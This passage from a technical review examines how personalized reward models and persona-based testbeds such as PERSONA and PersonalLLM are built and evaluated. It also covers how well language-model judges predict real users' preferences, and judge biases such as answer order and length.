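Some of the conflict comes from errors in preparing the data. LoRe's published code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, which left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected text. A model could distinguish the two by punctuation alone. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the error, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the general-purpose model it started from.

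Tests also differ in their baselines. In VPL's original test, the global model could do no better than chance, but in PersonalRewardBench it had more training data than the methods it was compared with. A personalized method can therefore look excellent against the first baseline and useless against the second.

The largest difference may be in how strongly users disagree. Eldagla and colleagues gave 60 artificial users individual tastes and had them all judge the same responses. For these users, using each user's own reward instead of another user's raised accuracy by 40 points. On PRISM and Community Alignment, it made almost no difference.

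A shortage of data does not easily explain the lack of improvement. In Community Alignment, even the 141 users with at least 200 pairs each did not benefit. Fitting individual terms for unseen users from five pairs lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points, a change within the margin of error. When the researchers added two opposite artificial tastes to the PRISM data, their method raised accuracy from 54% to 83% with only 15 pairs per user.

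The method could still have missed weaker individual tastes, which would be consistent with the gains of about one point that Cai et al. and Lee et al. found for unseen PRISM users.

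## Building a testbed of synthetic personas

Held-out preference pairs can test a reward model, but not the new responses that a policy writes with its help. PRISM's participants have never seen those responses, so researchers would have to go back and ask them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this two years after the original survey, when 530 of the 1,500 participants returned to compare four models. Sessions averaged 52 minutes and paid £12 an hour, or about £5,500 in total. Testing a fifth model would mean recalling everyone again.

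A persona-based testbed uses invented users, who are always available. It fixes a set of personas, prompts and simulated preferences, so every new method is tested on the same users and anyone can repeat the test. But its designers must decide who the users are and what they prefer, and those decisions determine what a good score means.

### Inventing the people

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, built their users in four steps:

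1. **Draw a record.** They sampled attributes from the individual survey responses that the US Census Bureau publishes. Ordinary census tables show how many people are over 70 and how many have high incomes, but seldom how many are both. Individual records preserve such combinations.
2. **Remove contradictions.** GPT-4 read each profile and rejected about 8.5% as inconsistent, such as a child with a large salary.
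3. **Add a personality.** A program drew scores for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) using probabilities from a standard personality questionnaire. It took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list the researchers had written.
4. **Fill in the rest.** GPT-4 wrote the open-ended fields, such as lifestyle.

A full persona has up to 33 attributes. One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who votes Democrat, gardens, and gestures with her hands when she talks. Another is a 10-year-old girl who prefers to express herself by drawing.

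The second step relies on GPT-4 to judge plausibility, so it may also reject unusual people who could exist. *Persona Generators* (2026) instead uses evolutionary search to improve the program that writes the personas until it produces rare combinations of traits.

PERSONA has 1,586 personas according to its abstract, but its conclusion lists 1,000 for training and 568 for testing, a total of 1,568. The larger total is probably right, because the dataset's 317,200 preference pairs come to exactly 200 for each of 1,586 personas.

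### Giving them questions

Castricato and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM's 8,011 conversations. They dropped prompts that had no question mark or fewer than five words, and those that GPT-4 classified as uncontroversial. They reserved 868 of the remaining 3,868 prompts for testing.

Using real people's questions avoids the skew in topics that can appear when a model chooses them. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play PRISM participants and choose its own topics, it favoured long-running policy debates such as universal basic income. The real participants also raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news.

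PERSONA assigns prompts to personas at random. If each persona asked its own typical questions, a model could learn which opinions go with which topics without learning about the user. Random assignment prevents this, but it also produces unrealistic conversations. For example, the 10-year-old could be assigned a question about immigration policy, and her "preference" between two answers would be a guess about a conversation that would never happen.

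Each persona has 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs. Half of the test pairs use prompts from the reserved set, so researchers can test a method on new questions as well as on new users.

### A generic answer against a rewritten one

To make each pair of answers, GPT-4 first answered the question without seeing the persona. It then read the persona, criticized its answer from the persona's point of view, and rewrote the answer. Castricato and colleagues recorded the rewritten answer as the persona's choice. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time.

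They didn't have the persona rank several ordinary sampled answers, as developers usually do with human raters, because they feared the answers would be too similar for different personas to disagree about. Zhang and colleagues later found a narrow range of values in language models' answers, which is consistent with that concern.

The instructions for rewriting create a serious flaw. For every persona, they tell GPT-4 that the person likes short answers and will hate long ones, and that the new answer must have fewer tokens than the original. If GPT-4 followed these instructions, an unpersonalized reward model, which should score 50% as a control, could get nearly every pair right by choosing the shorter answer.

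Even without the length instruction, a reward model could learn to recognize the style of rewritten answers and ignore the persona, because the rewritten answer is always preferred. A better pair would contain one answer rewritten for this persona and one rewritten for another. If both personas judge the pair and each prefers the answer rewritten for it, a reward model that ignores the user scores exactly 50%, as in RMGAP.

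The 96% figure has the same weakness, since GPT-4 might choose the rewritten answer whichever persona it is given. Testing it with the wrong persona would show how much of the agreement depends on the right one.

### One model in every role

GPT-4 checked the personas, wrote part of them, selected the prompts, wrote both answers and judged the result. This makes the preference data circular. Suppose GPT-4 associates retired Democrats who garden with a preference for answers that mention community. It adds a mention of community to the rewritten answer, then picks that answer when it plays the persona. A reward model trained on these pairs learns the same association and gets a high score.

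These results would be the same even if the belief were false. In a hypothetical case where only 60% of real people who fit the description liked such answers, GPT-4's judgments could still match each other 96% of the time. But a reward model that had learned the rule perfectly would predict those people's choices correctly only 60% of the time.

Castricato and colleagues deliberately used one model so that they could evaluate methods under the same preferences that produced the training data, and so that differences in models' ability wouldn't affect the comparison. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms. An algorithm that can't learn a consistent artificial taste from 100 pairs is unlikely to learn a real one, so the testbed can rule methods out, but it can't show that a method that passes will satisfy real users. FSPO's results with 50 people do suggest that training on synthetic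 choices can transfer to some extent. Assigning preferences at random, instead of letting a model infer them from demographics, at least keeps the model's stereotypes out of the labels.

### What the human check measured

Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people online to check GPT-4's role-playing, assigning four to each of 20 personas. Each participant read one persona and chose between answers to ten questions, with instructions to choose as the persona would and disregard their own preferences. The researchers then compared the majority choice of three participants with GPT-4's choice.

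They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if the two sides chose independently. For GPT-4, kappa was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If each side picks each of two options half the time, p_e is 0.5, and this range corresponds to agreement on 80% to 90% of questions.

The result shows that people and GPT-4 draw similar conclusions from the same description, but not that either can predict what a person who fits the description would choose. If the participants and GPT-4 shared a stereotype about older gardeners, for example, kappa would go up. To test prediction, researchers would need to describe real people and compare the guesses with those people's own choices.

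The paper is also unclear about which model imitates personas best. It calls GPT-4's agreement with people high, then reports that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more.

The researchers also tested whether one attribute dominates. For each attribute, they made 40 personas with three other attributes each, then added the attribute and measured how often the choices changed. No attribute dominated. This is reassuring about the variety of the simulated preferences, but it again shows only how a model reads the descriptions.

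### PERSONA Bench

PERSONA Bench, the benchmark built on these personas, tests policies instead of reward models. A policy answers a question for a persona, and a judge model that is given the persona decides whether the answer needs revising to suit that person. The score is the share of answers that need no revision.

Policies that knew nothing about the persona scored about 5%, almost regardless of their size. General quality alone evidently adds little to the score, so this test controls for it much better than the preference pairs do. Policies did best when they first summarized the parts of the persona relevant to the question and then answered. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered scores according to the paper's text, but raised them according to the caption of its chart. When policies had up to 16 attempts per question, Llama 3 70B beat every OpenAI model tested, including GPT-4o.

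In the main evaluation, the policy and the judge receive the same persona description. PERSONA Bench therefore measures how well a policy uses that description, not how well it infers someone's taste.

### Users made from reward models

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) defines each simulated user's reward as a weighted sum of scores from ten public reward models that do well on standard tests, without describing the user.

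The testbed's responses come from eight strong language models, each of which answered 10,402 open-ended prompts drawn from existing datasets. All the answers are meant to be good, so that a choice between them reflects taste. Any synthetic user can score any answer, including one from a new policy.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random non-negative numbers that sum to 1, with a parameter α that controls how evenly they are spread. The sum of the squared weights is 1 if a single reward model has all the weight and 0.1 if all ten share it equally. Its average is (1 + α)/(1 + 10α), which is 0.7 at α = 0.05, the value in the main experiments. Most users are therefore close copies of one reward model, so a thousand of them fall roughly into ten types, with some variation within each.

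They still disagree more than the persona-based users that Zollo and colleagues simulated. One answer won a majority of users' votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with almost 90% for 1,000 written personas. At least five of the eight answers were somebody's favourite on about 60% of prompts, compared with 30% for the personas. The comparison puts personas at a disadvantage, though, because one ordinary reward model scored the answers for all of them. The descriptions may have had little effect on its scores, and a model that is better at role-playing might have produced more varied choices.

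PersonalLLM avoids several problems with PERSONA. No model both writes an answer for a simulated user and confirms that the user likes it. The preferences don't depend on stereotypes about age or race, and answer length has no uniform effect on them. The reward models are public, so the simulated users won't change when a company updates or withdraws a model.

But these users have no biography, stated wishes or reasons. Unlike real people, they never contradict themselves. Developers also trained the underlying reward models to capture what people in general prefer. When those models disagree, at least some of them may be wrong, so their differences may not match the tastes of any real user.

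The design also favours reward factorization, because these users' rewards are exactly what that method assumes, a weighted sum of shared components, which here are the ten reward models. It is therefore more surprising that LoRe and PReF did worse than a global reward model on unseen PersonalLLM users in Lee and colleagues' tests.

Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with the US public on OpinionQA, a set of opinion-poll questions with real answers. The score is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions of answers. The simulated users scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. However, a wide spread of answers seems to raise the score. In the comparison with white Americans, for example, OpenAI's small early model ada scored 0.817, close to the simulated users' 0.832, while the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored 0.699. Zollo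 and colleagues present their users as a challenging environment for developing methods and don't claim that they closely resemble people.

Even here, an improvement can come from something other than personalization. In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 3 8B up to five of a user's past choices before it answered. Its answers scored higher than with no examples, even when they presented the user's least favourite responses as favourites. All eight models that wrote the examples were stronger than Llama 3 8B, so it could learn to write better answers from any of them.

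### Whom the personas represent

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 that used synthetic personas. In 43% of them, the personas stood for an unspecified general population. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and 60% used wholly artificial interactions, such as telling a model that "a person" is politically liberal. A third reused an existing set of personas unchanged, so a flaw in one set can affect the results of many studies.

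The review ends with a checklist of six topics. Applied to the two testbeds above, it gives:

| Topic | PERSONA | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Application: what is the task? | Answering controversial questions | Answering open-ended prompts |
| Population: who are the users? | US residents, including children | No particular group of people |
| Data source: where do they come from? | Census records, sampled traits and GPT-4 | Ten public reward models |
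| Ecological validity: is the situation realistic? | Real questions, assigned to personas at random | Existing prompts, with a choice of eight answers |
| Reproducibility: can others repeat it? | Public data, but a proprietary judge model | Public data, code and reward models |
| Generalizability: do the researchers state its limits? | Yes, including the restriction to the US | Yes, including unrealistic users |

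A large set of personas can still be unrepresentative. *PersonaFactory* (2026) offers 743,010 profiles from 177 countries, but they are younger, better educated and more at ease with technology than the populations of those countries. With a small set, people can at least check every entry. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) started with 150 one-sentence personas from a public collection and kept 137. Its researchers then checked the life events and preferences a model had added to each.

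### Adding detail

A one-sentence persona leaves most choices undetermined, so the model playing it must guess. *DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) generates about 200 attributes per person to reduce this guessing. It first extracts personal attributes from 62,224 exchanges between users and chatbots and organizes them into a tree of 8,496 entries, with "vegan", for example, under food preferences. To create a persona, the system picks basic facts such as age and occupation from fixed tables, because language models tend to repeat the same few defaults. A model then writes values and life stories that fit those facts. Finally, the system draws further attributes from the tree, half of them closely related to the basic facts and the rest less so, and the model fills them in one at a time.

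GPT-4o found an average of 51 attributes in each finished description, compared with 39 for OpenCharacter, an earlier persona generator, and 4 for PersonaHub, a collection of a billion short personas. GPT-4o also rated the new personas as more distinctive, at 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.86 for OpenCharacter and 2.50 for PersonaHub.

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to answer requests, such as planning a holiday, for each persona. Answers based on the detailed personas scored 5.6% higher on average across ten measures of personalization than those based on OpenCharacter's. One measure counts how many of the user's attributes an answer uses, which gives longer descriptions an advantage. Quality peaked at 200 to 250 attributes and fell at 300.

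A comparison with real survey data is more informative. Simulated citizens of six countries answered six questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. On one measure of the gap between simulated and real answers, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the detailed personas averaged 0.32, OpenCharacter's averaged 0.37, and a model told only which country to represent averaged 0.57. The paper emphasizes the 43% improvement over the country-only model, but the improvement over OpenCharacter is 13%. The detailed personas also did worse than one of the two alternatives in 5 of 24 comparisons.

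The paper reports personality test answers that are 17% closer to real people's answers than those from the model when it was told only the country. But two of the three methods have exactly the same four results for Argentina and India, which looks like a copying error.

Other evidence suggests that extra detail can make personas worse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas of four types, including some that follow PERSONA's method of having a model fill in a template. The simplest type, which contained only age, sex, race and state drawn from census data, came closest to the real results of US presidential elections. The more a model added to the descriptions, the further left the simulated voters moved. With free-form biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B, every state voted Democrat in the simulated 2024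 election. The personas' tastes also shifted towards environmentally friendly cars and towards *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

The source of the details may explain the conflict. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that details taken from real people leave a model less room to apply its own biases, while details the model invents amplify them. Wang and colleagues' system also invents most details, but it takes the basic facts from tables and the list of attributes from real conversations. Adding attributes may also make personas more alike. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models' internal representations of different personas moved closer together as descriptions gained attributes. Longer prompts alone did not have this effect.

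### Matching a population

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) bases its personas on real people, then adjusts the mix to match a population. A language model summarized the posts of individual bloggers, Twitter users and Reddit users into more than 160,000 short personas. Another model then answered a Big Five personality questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of a million people.

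They corrected the mix in two stages. The first gives each persona a weight,

w = (density of real people with similar answers) / (density of personas with similar answers)

and keeps the 70% with the highest weights. If 25% of real people but only 10% of personas give very anxious answers, those personas have a weight of 2.5 and are likely to stay. The second stage uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another. Personas whose answers lie far from those of the real people they are matched with become less likely to enter the final set of 5,000.

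The table shows the average error over four measures of distance from real people's answers:

| Personas | Big Five test used for the correction | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing set | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| From social media, uncorrected | 0.264 | 0.239 |
| From social media, corrected | 0.186 | 0.226 |

Correcting the mix reduced the error by 29% on the test it was fitted to, but by only 5% on the other questionnaires. Deriving the personas from real people's writing helped far more on those questionnaires, where the error was 29% lower than with the best existing set. This supports the view that the improvement comes from real detail. *MPTA* (2025) also builds its personas from people who answered surveys.

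A testbed can match a population perfectly and still get individual personas wrong. In the earlier example, sixty users wanted short answers and forty wanted long ones. A testbed could reproduce that split exactly but give the taste for short answers to the wrong sixty personas. It could still test whether an algorithm learns a user's taste from that user's choices. But a method that guesses tastes from descriptions would learn the wrong associations and score highly for it. Human labels don't necessarily solve this problem. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) has 8,298 test cases labelled by people, but the annotators judged how well responses suited predefined personas, not what they wanted for themselves.

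## How well language-model judges predict real users' preferences

Designers of persona-based testbeds usually have a judge model predict which of two responses a user would prefer, given the question and a description of the user. Researchers who study real users often do the same. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalization from one 2025 conference. More than half relied on judge models, but only ten checked whether the judge was reliable, and only two ran studies with a system's own users.

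In first-person evaluation, users judge responses for themselves, while in third-person evaluation another person or a model predicts what those users would like. A judge model with a persona in its prompt always does third-person evaluation, as does a crowdworker who reads the same persona. Researchers can therefore compare a judge's predictions with users' own judgments or with other third-person predictions, and the two comparisons give very different results.

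### Judges against users' own choices

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) reports the first systematic test. The test used four datasets that record what a person chose or wrote, and gave the judge a short list of facts about that person.

| Dataset | What the judge had to identify | Cases | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The chatbot answer the user rated higher | 991 | 73% |
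| OpinionQA | The person's answer to an opinion-poll question | 3,015 | 64% |
| Empathetic Conversation | The essay the person wrote about a sad news story | 506 | 59% |
| Personal Reddit | The post the person wrote | 523 | 95% |

Guessing would score 50% on each. The Reddit result is high because the posts were chosen to reveal their authors' age, job or location, so the judge only had to match a text to a list of facts. Only PRISM records a preference between chatbot responses.

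On PRISM, the judge's accuracy was 73% with the persona and 68.5% without any information about the user. The persona added about four points on PRISM, six on OpinionQA and nine on the essays. (The caption to this comparison names another model, Command R+, but the figures with personas are GPT-4's.) Most of the judge's success on PRISM therefore came from recognizing the answer that people in general would prefer, which a global reward model also does.

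### Persona sparsity

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to persona sparsity, meaning that a persona contains nothing relevant to the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, hardly helps predict what they like to drink. The PRISM personas consisted of nine demographic facts, such as age, religion and marital status, and left out the users' own instructions on how an AI should behave.

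The description of a user limits how accurately any judge model, however good, can predict that user's preferences. If 63 of 100 people who fit the same description prefer answer A, the best possible judge picks A every time and is right for 63% of them. Extra details raise that limit only if they help distinguish the people who prefer A from those who don't. Even with a perfect description, the judge would still make some errors because people are inconsistent in their own choices.

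### Keeping only the confident judgements

Since some descriptions are informative and others are not, Dong and colleagues had each judge output a certainty score from 1 to 100. They instructed the judges to give scores above 80 only when the profile contained direct and explicit evidence, and then used 80 as the threshold for high certainty.

| Dataset | Cases with high certainty | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
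|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 120 of 991 | 91% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 480 of 3,015 | 80% | 60% |
| Empathetic Conversation | 4 of 506 | 100% | 59% |

In these results, accuracy improves, but GPT-4 gives no reliable judgment on at least 84% of cases in each dataset.

The meaning of high certainty also depends on the dataset. On OpinionQA, it seems to reflect how informative the persona is. When Dong and colleagues removed everything from the persona except religion, the number of high-certainty cases fell from 480 to 10. On PRISM, the same change left 92 of the 120 high-certainty cases, and GPT-4 was right on 88% of them. Religion rarely determines which chatbot answer someone likes, so GPT-4 was probably certain because one answer was plainly better, as Dong and colleagues also suggest. The 91% accuracy therefore comes mostly from easy cases, where personalization matters least.

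A certainty threshold that works for one model may be useless for another. GPT-3.5 was right on 57% of the OpinionQA cases it was certain about and 58% of the others. Command R+ reported high certainty on only two of the 3,015 cases. Judges allowed to declare a tie seldom did so.

### People guessing for someone else

Dong and colleagues gave 300 of the OpinionQA cases to 30 American crowdworkers. Three crowdworkers read each profile and predicted the person's answer, and the majority answer counted as the crowd's prediction. The crowd was right 63% of the time and GPT-4 62%, a difference of three cases. Individual crowdworkers were right 60% of the time. On predictions made with high confidence, GPT-4 got 38 of 48 right and the crowd 30 of 42, too few cases to show that either was better.

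GPT-4 could therefore have replaced the crowdworkers without much loss, but the crowdworkers were a poor guide to what the real person would say. A judge that always agreed with the crowd would still have been wrong about that person more than a third of the time.

Errors of this size distort comparisons between systems. If users prefer system A to system B with probability p, and the judge matches the user with probability a whichever system the user prefers, the judge will prefer A with probability

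q = a · p + (1 − a) · (1 − p)

If users prefer one system in 70% of comparisons (p = 0.70) and the judge agrees with them 63% of the time (a = 0.63), the judge picks that system in only 55% of comparisons (q = 0.55), so a clear win looks like a narrow one. Detecting it takes about 1/(2a − 1)² ≈ 15 times as many comparisons as asking users would, though using the judge may still be cheaper. This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes favour neither system. When they favour one, more comparisons only make the wrong answer look more certain. In the test of *Personalized Soups*, GPT-4 and human judges ranked different methods first, although the margins were small.

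### Newer judges and third-person ratings

Judge models have improved since 2024, so *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* tested five recent ones. The researchers extracted facts about real users, such as their job or interests, from a public archive of chatbot conversations. Models then answered new prompts with and without the relevant facts. Three crowdworkers and the five judges compared 80 of these response pairs, rating from 1 to 5 how much they preferred the personalized response in light of each fact. Each crowdworker gave 367 ratings.

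| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with the crowdworkers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 3.18 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

The reward models trained on the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.3, no better than the strongest judges. Every judge rated personalization more favorably than the crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers rated 55% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. Llama had the highest correlation but the most inflated ratings, so checking only the correlation would have missed the inflation.

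These numbers are better than they look, because the crowdworkers agreed only weakly with one another, with an average correlation of r = 0.325. A fourth crowdworker who agreed with the others equally well would have a correlation of roughly 3r/√(3 + 6r), or 0.44, with the average of the first three. The three best judges fall somewhat short of that. The crowdworkers were also guessing on behalf of strangers, so the study doesn't show whether they or the judges were closer to what the original users would have liked.

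Agreement between judge models is poor evidence of reliability, because the models can share a standard that differs from people's. In an earlier step of the same study, people and models decided whether a given fact about a user should affect the answer to a given prompt. The average kappa was 0.60 between two models, 0.43 between two people, and only 0.30 between a model and a person.

### Newer judges and first-person choices

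Balepur and colleagues compared language-model judges with real users. They built MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a profile from papers the user selects, suggests ways to tailor an answer, and writes a report. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists tried it with their own research questions. They gave 1,044 verdicts on its profiles, suggestions and reports, and were satisfied in 73% of cases.

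The researchers identified nine common problems from the other 27%. Some profiles, for example, claimed that a habit appeared in all of a user's papers when it was in only a few, and some suggestions would have made the report too narrow. For each problem, four judge models predicted whether the user had liked an output. They received the material the user had seen, a definition of the problem and six solved examples. Each disliked output came with two that the same user had liked, so always predicting "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that on any of the nine problems. Removing the examples or the definitions didn't help.

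The tests were small, however. With 60 outputs, a judge would have to be right well over 80% of the time to pass the study's strict significance test, so some judges may have had a modest ability to predict satisfaction that the tests missed. The participants were also all computer scientists using one tool.

A description may be the wrong evidence to give a judge. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead gave judges people's own past choices. They had 32 trained annotators make 4,200 judgements about which of two chatbot responses was more helpful or more harmless, with "neutral" as a third option. Afterwards, the annotators watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. Four language models then tried to predict each annotator's other judgements.

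| What the judge knew about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 50% |
| Past judgements, average of all settings | 48% | 51% |
| Eight past judgements with reasons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 56% |

(Random guessing would score 33%.)

Some of the improvement was specific to the annotator, since accuracy was three to four points lower with another annotator's examples. But the personalized judge did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's own most frequent answer. It was about two points worse than this rule on harmlessness and four points better on helpfulness. Accuracy also varied between people, from 39% to 66% on helpfulness. The judges did worst on annotators who often answered "neutral" or disagreed with everyone else. A personalized judge would be most useful for the annotators who disagreed with everyone else.

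*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found similar accuracy for podcast recommendations. GPT-4.1 judged the recommendations using profiles based on people's listening histories. Its verdicts scored between 0.64 and 0.67 on three measures of agreement with the listeners' verdicts.

### Why other studies report 90% agreement

Much higher figures are common too. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, report a weighted kappa of 0.87 between GPT-4.1 and human annotators. Their benchmark tests whether an assistant uses stored preferences sensibly. For example, the assistant should ignore a user's preference for music with a strong rhythm when the user asks for something to fall asleep to. The benchmark fixes the correct use of each preference in advance. GPT-4.1 and two annotators followed the same written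 guidelines to score each response from 0 to 5 on five kinds of error.

Weighted kappa suits such scales because it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)² · O_ij / Σ(i − j)² · E_ij

O_ij is the share of responses that one rater scored i and the other j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. A one-point gap counts 1/25 as much as a five-point gap, so raters who often differ by one point can still have a high kappa.

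The judge in this study had to check a response against a known answer, which is easier than predicting an unstated preference. For example, a reader can tell whether a bedtime playlist contains loud music, but not whether a particular person would rather listen to whale song or a podcast. The 0.87 shows that GPT-4.1 applied the guidelines much as people did, but no user said whether they liked the responses.

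*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports 90% agreement between its judge and nine graduate students. The students read the same profile as the judge and chose the response they found more personalized and useful for the user it described, rather than for themselves.

Even raters choosing on someone else's behalf can disagree often when they lack a clear standard to judge against. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a language-model judge and human annotators both chose on behalf of a persona. They agreed on 89.5% of comparisons with the original prompts but only 50% with personalized ones. Agreement between two humans fell from 94% to 40%. The personalized sample was very small, so its exact figures are unreliable. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found a similar contrast between criteria. The persona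 did not settle subjective qualities, such as whether the tone was appropriate, and human annotators agreed only weakly about them.

Before the interviews, Balepur and colleagues asked a language-model judge whether personalized or generic suggestions better matched the profiles of synthetic users. It picked the personalized ones 91% to 95% of the time, and one of the researchers agreed with 93% of its verdicts in a sample. But when five real users tried an early version of the tool, they liked about 60% of the personalized suggestions and about the same share of the generic ones. Five people are too few to show that personalization had no benefit, but evidently a suggestion can match a user's profile without being one the user wants.

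### How to validate a judge

Existing statistical tests assess whether a judge model can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one annotator at a time and tests whether the model or that annotator better matches the rest. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends this method to datasets in which different people annotate different items, and finds that about 100 items are often enough. Both measure how well the model reproduces the judgments that annotators share. That is suitable for replacing crowdworkers, but a judge that follows the group will be wrong about a user with unusual tastes.

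The studies above suggest a different procedure for a personalized judge:

1. Collect first-person choices. Users compare responses to their own requests, written by the kinds of system that the judge will later assess. They also repeat some comparisons a few days later, because their consistency limits the accuracy that any judge can reach.
2. Calculate agreement separately for each user, then average across users and report the spread. When users have made few choices, pool those who often disagree with the majority.
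3. Compare the judge with simple guesses: the most common answer overall, and each user's own most common answer. Run the judge again with no description and with another user's description; accuracy should fall both times.
4. Choose a rule for abstaining with one group of users and test it on another. Report how many cases remain as well as the accuracy on them.

For the last step, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides a method with a guarantee. The developer picks a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and starts from a very high confidence threshold. At each threshold, the method counts the judge's errors on the calibration cases where its confidence meets the threshold, and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. It lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one before that limit exceeds the developer's chosen maximum.

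Suppose 120 judgements pass a certainty threshold and 11 of them are wrong, much as in GPT-4's high-certainty cases on PRISM. The observed error rate is 9%, but the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 13.5%. The threshold is therefore acceptable to a developer who tolerates 15% errors but not to one who tolerates at most 10%.

The full method passes uncertain cases from cheaper judges to stronger ones. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts with a target of 90% agreement, it gave a verdict on 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its probability was at least 90% met the target in only 42%. Jung and colleagues also found that the certainty a model states in words is a weak signal of whether its judgement is correct. On another dataset, GPT-4's stated certainty was higher for a correct judgement than for an incorrect one only 55% of the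 time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging over five prompts, each with examples from a different annotator, raised this to 72%.

The original target was the majority's choice. A developer can substitute each user's own choice, but the guarantee then covers the average over users and may not hold for a minority. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, which ten choices by one person are not. Using one calibration case per user avoids that problem but requires recruiting more people. Users still have to judge the cases on which the judge model abstains.

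## Detecting and cancelling judge bias

A judge model's bias toward one system can be mistaken for personalization. This happens whenever personalized responses have more of some feature that the judge rewards for every user. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and a personalized policy writes longer answers because it adds details about the user. The policy would win every comparison, even if the details were about someone else.

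| Source of bias | How it can pass for personalization |
|---|---|
| Order | The personalized response always appears in the position the judge favors |
| Length | Details about the user make the response longer |
| General quality | The personalized policy writes better answers for everyone |
| Familiar tone | The response sounds as if it knows the user |
| Model family | The personalized policy is related to the judge and the baseline is not |
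| Stereotypes | The policy and the judge make the same assumptions about people like the user |
| Preference leakage | The judge, or a relative of it, produced the policy's training data |

### Order

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, shown in both orders, and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. With Qwen 3 8B as judge, a system only as good as its rival would win 69% of comparisons if its answers were always in the favored position. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would not reveal the problem, because Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts.

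A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in that study, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the order affected Haiku's verdict on 908 pairs. It picked whichever summary came second on 794 of them, and whichever came first on one.

Indecision can also make verdicts change with the order. If a judge picks the response it prefers with probability p in each order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q, they differ with probability q² + (1 − q)², which can approach 100%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that four open-weight judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts on average. Gemma 2 reversed 78.8%, the rate expected if it ignored the content and picked the first response 88%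 of the time.

Scoring each response separately avoids this problem, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that these scores depend on the order of the criteria in the judge's rubric. Switching from one fixed order to a balanced mix of orders changed gpt-oss-120b's top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases, even though this judge had the lowest average bias in the study.

### Length

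Length bias may have faded in newer judges. In Norman and colleagues' test, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But they used only one set of instructions and did not control for answer quality. If the longer answers were better on average, even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation, so a value near zero is hard to interpret.

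In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) controlled for differences in content, using 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. Judges from the Gemma and Qwen families strongly preferred longer answers, while the human researchers had no significant length preference. Telling the judges to disregard length left at least 97% of their verdicts unchanged.

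A more direct test is to add harmless filler to a response and check whether the judge rates it higher. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a bias on this test of 0.55 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models.

### Writing as if it knew the user

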